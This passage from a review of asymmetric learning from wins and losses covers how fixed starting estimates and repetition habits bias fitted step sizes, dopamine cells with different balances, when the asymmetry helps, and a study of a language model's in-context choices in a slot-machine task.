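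Suppose a person starts with an estimate of 0 for both symbols and learns from wins (reward 1) and losses (reward 0) with the same step size, 0.4. After a win on A, the estimate for A is 0.4 above the estimate for B. After a loss on A, the two estimates are still equal. A researcher who assumes that both estimates started at 0.5 would need a₊ = 0.8 to explain the difference after the win, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a₋ = 0 to explain why there is no difference after the loss. The person would appear extremely optimistic, although the true step sizes are equal. If the person had instead started at 1, the same reasoning would give a₊ = 0 and a₋ = 0.8.

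More trials do not quickly remove the problem, because a person's estimate of a symbol stays at its starting value until they try it. After a lucky first choice, they may not try the other symbols for a long time.

Ni and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating 1,050 datasets with combinations of five starting estimates and seven pairs of step sizes. A model with the starting estimate fixed at 0.5 overestimated a₊ − a₋ when the true starting estimate was lower and underestimated it when the true starting estimate was higher. Sometimes it reversed the direction of the asymmetry. A model that also fitted the starting estimate recovered the correct direction in every case.

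They then fitted both models to real choices. In the first experiment, 27 people chose between symbols with fixed probabilities, with 32 trials per pair. In the second, about the same number chose between slot machines whose probabilities drifted over 100 trials.

| Task | Start fixed at the middle | Start estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, gains | No significant difference | a₋ larger |
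| Fixed probabilities, losses | No significant difference | a₋ larger |
| Drifting probabilities, gains | No significant difference | a₋ larger |
| Drifting probabilities, losses | a₋ larger | a₋ larger |
| Drifting probabilities, gains and losses | a₋ larger | a₋ larger |

The asymmetry persisted after the correction and became consistently pessimistic. People's step sizes in the two models were strongly correlated, at 0.82 to 0.96. Studies of which people learn more from losses are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but studies of whether people in general learn more from losses than from gains are not.

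The starting expectation also helps to explain why people often come to prefer one of two equally good symbols, a preference that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of optimistic learning. Someone who expects little and wins on the first symbol has no reason to try the other. When both symbols paid out 75 per cent of the time, the preference was stronger in people with lower starting estimates (a correlation of −0.60).

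Estimating the starting belief doesn't always produce a pessimistic result. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* also estimated it, and still attributed children's greater optimism to weaker learning from negative outcomes.

### A habit of repeating choices

Many people also tend to repeat their last choice whatever the outcome. Suppose the learner in the first example with equal step sizes of 0.25 also has a small bonus for repeating, which adds 0.375 to β(V_A − V_B). Its chances of picking A again become 73 per cent after a win and 44 per cent after a loss, exactly the same as for the learner with step sizes of 0.4 and 0.1. One trial cannot distinguish the two learners, but a longer sequence can if the researcher's model includes a repetition bonus. This is because the bonus depends on past choices and the value estimates depend on past rewards.

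Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, compared 72 models of choices between two buttons and found that some people tended to repeat their last press, but more tended to alternate. These habits varied between people about as much as learning did. A model that ignored these habits would make repeaters look optimistic and alternators look pessimistic. Alternation may be less common in other tasks, because the best button in this one often changed from one trial to the next.

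The correction by Ni and colleagues is also somewhat doubtful because their models had no term for repetition. Their estimated starting values were close to the worst possible outcome, for example 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the drifting task with gains. It seems unlikely that people who knew they could win expected almost never to win. But a start near 0 has much the same effect as a repetition habit, because no outcome can then lower a tried symbol's estimate below that of an untried one. If the low start partly reflects repetition, the correction may have exaggerated the pessimism. Fitting the starting value and a repetition term to the same data would test this.

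### Dopamine cells with different balances

Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues reported that these cells in mice differ in how they weight the two. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which Dabney co-wrote, summarises the findings. When the mice received unpredictable amounts of juice, some cells responded more steeply to amounts above their expectation and others to amounts below it, with a smooth range in between.

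Each cell also had a reversal point, the amount of juice that left its firing unchanged, which serves as a measure of the cell's prediction. Cells with steeper positive responses had higher reversal points. This pattern would arise if each cell belonged to a learner with its own ratio of a₊ to a₋, since those learners settle at different expectiles. Dabney and colleagues used the cells' responses to reconstruct a distribution close to the actual distribution of juice amounts.

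Simpler mechanisms could produce some of the same data. A cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so one that normally fires slowly can lower its rate only slightly when an outcome is worse than expected. The cells might also share one curved response to juice and differ only in their thresholds. For example, let a cell's response be the square root of the amount, minus a threshold, with amounts between 0 and 16. The average slope above the reversal point is then one fifth of the slope below it for a cell that reverses at 1, and three sevenths for a cell that reverses at 9. Cells with higher reversal points again have relatively steeper positive responses, without any learning of expectiles. However, this curve never makes the positive side steeper than the negative side, and Dabney and colleagues found cells whose positive side was steeper.

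The recordings also measure how strongly cells respond to errors, not how much the animal changes its estimates. Even if each cell drives unequal learning, the animal need not be biased, because optimistic and pessimistic cells can balance each other out.

Botvinick and colleagues propose that depression upsets this balance by silencing mainly optimistic cells. Among the three learners that valued a coin flip at 0.333, 0.5 and 0.667, silencing the most optimistic would lower the average from 0.5 to 0.417. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 would keep its value, so the animal would become more pessimistic and more averse to risk. Studies of stressed rodents suggest that some dopamine cells do fall silent. Botvinick and colleagues say the most speculative part of their theory is that these are mostly the optimistic cells.

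### When unequal step sizes help

Wrong estimates can still lead to better choices. Cazé and van der Meer analysed this in 2013 for choices between two options with yes-or-no rewards. The expectile formula shows how this can happen, and the table gives the difference between the estimates for two options whose chances of reward differ by 10 percentage points.

| Chances of reward | a₊ = 4a₋ | a₊ = a₋ | a₋ = 4a₊ |
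|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

When rewards are rare, optimistic step sizes nearly double the difference between the two options' estimated values. With β = 10, a learner whose estimates have settled then picks the better option 87 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for equal step sizes. Pessimistic step sizes have the same advantage when rewards are common. But a learner with equal step sizes could also reach 87 per cent by raising β to about 19, so unequal step sizes help only if something limits how closely choices follow the estimates.

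This benefit also applies only to comparisons between options with similar biases. In the foraging task, people compared a known offer with an estimated reward rate, so the bias affected only the estimate and led them to reject good offers.

Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated how step sizes might evolve. In each generation, 1,000 learners chose repeatedly between a safer option and a riskier one with more variable payoffs. The more successful learners left more offspring, which inherited their a₊, a₋ and β with small changes. a₋ evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93 when the safer option paid more on average, and usually to below 0.25 when the riskier option did. Learners that faced four tasks, at least one of which rewarded risk, evolved a larger a₊ than a₋ on average.

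A small a₋ helps because a learner with a large a₋ abandons the riskier option after a single bad payoff and then gets no data to correct its estimate. Even a learner with equal step sizes can come to avoid risk this way. A learner with a small a₋ keeps trying the riskier option long enough to discover that it is good, and can still learn to prefer the safer option when that pays more.

The asymmetry still evolved when Homma and Takezawa also let learners evolve a habit of repeating choices. But learners with a single evolved step size did about as well as those with two, so the simulation does not show that evolution would favour two. Homma and Takezawa suggest that separate step sizes may instead come from how the brain is built.

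The best ratio also depends on how stable the environment is. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024), learners with a low a₋ earned more when reward probabilities were fixed. Those with a high a₋ earned more when the probabilities changed, because a run of losses is often the first sign of a change. People seem to make some adjustments of this kind. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017), they learned faster from wins when wins were the more changeable outcome, and likewise for losses. But Garrett and Daw noted in 2020 that experiments had not found people adjusting the ratio to how common rewards were.

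### Language models learning within a prompt

A language model can also learn from outcomes listed in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on a version of the task used by Lefebvre and colleagues. The prompt described slot machines in four casinos and listed the results so far, and the model chose the next machine. Over 50 runs of 96 choices each, the fitted step sizes averaged 0.87 for positive errors and 0.10 for negative ones, a larger gap than in people.

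In further tests, the prompt also gave the result of the machine the model had not chosen, and the fitted step size for that machine was larger for negative errors. When the prompt attributed some plays to someone else, a single step size was enough to describe learning from those plays. People had shown both patterns in an earlier experiment. Schubert and colleagues also found both patterns in small networks they trained to earn as much as possible on such tasks, and they take this as a sign that the asymmetry is a rational strategy.

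These fits have the same weaknesses as those for people. Schubert and colleagues fixed the starting estimates at the average reward and did not include a repetition habit. A learner with equal step sizes whose estimates started at 0 would appear, after one trial, to have step sizes of 0.8 and 0, close to the fitted 0.87 and 0.10. Good news about the chosen machine and bad news about the other both favour repeating the choice, so a repetition habit could also explain part of the results. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could explain the pattern. The fitted step sizes summarise the model's choices and do not show that it computes prediction errors.
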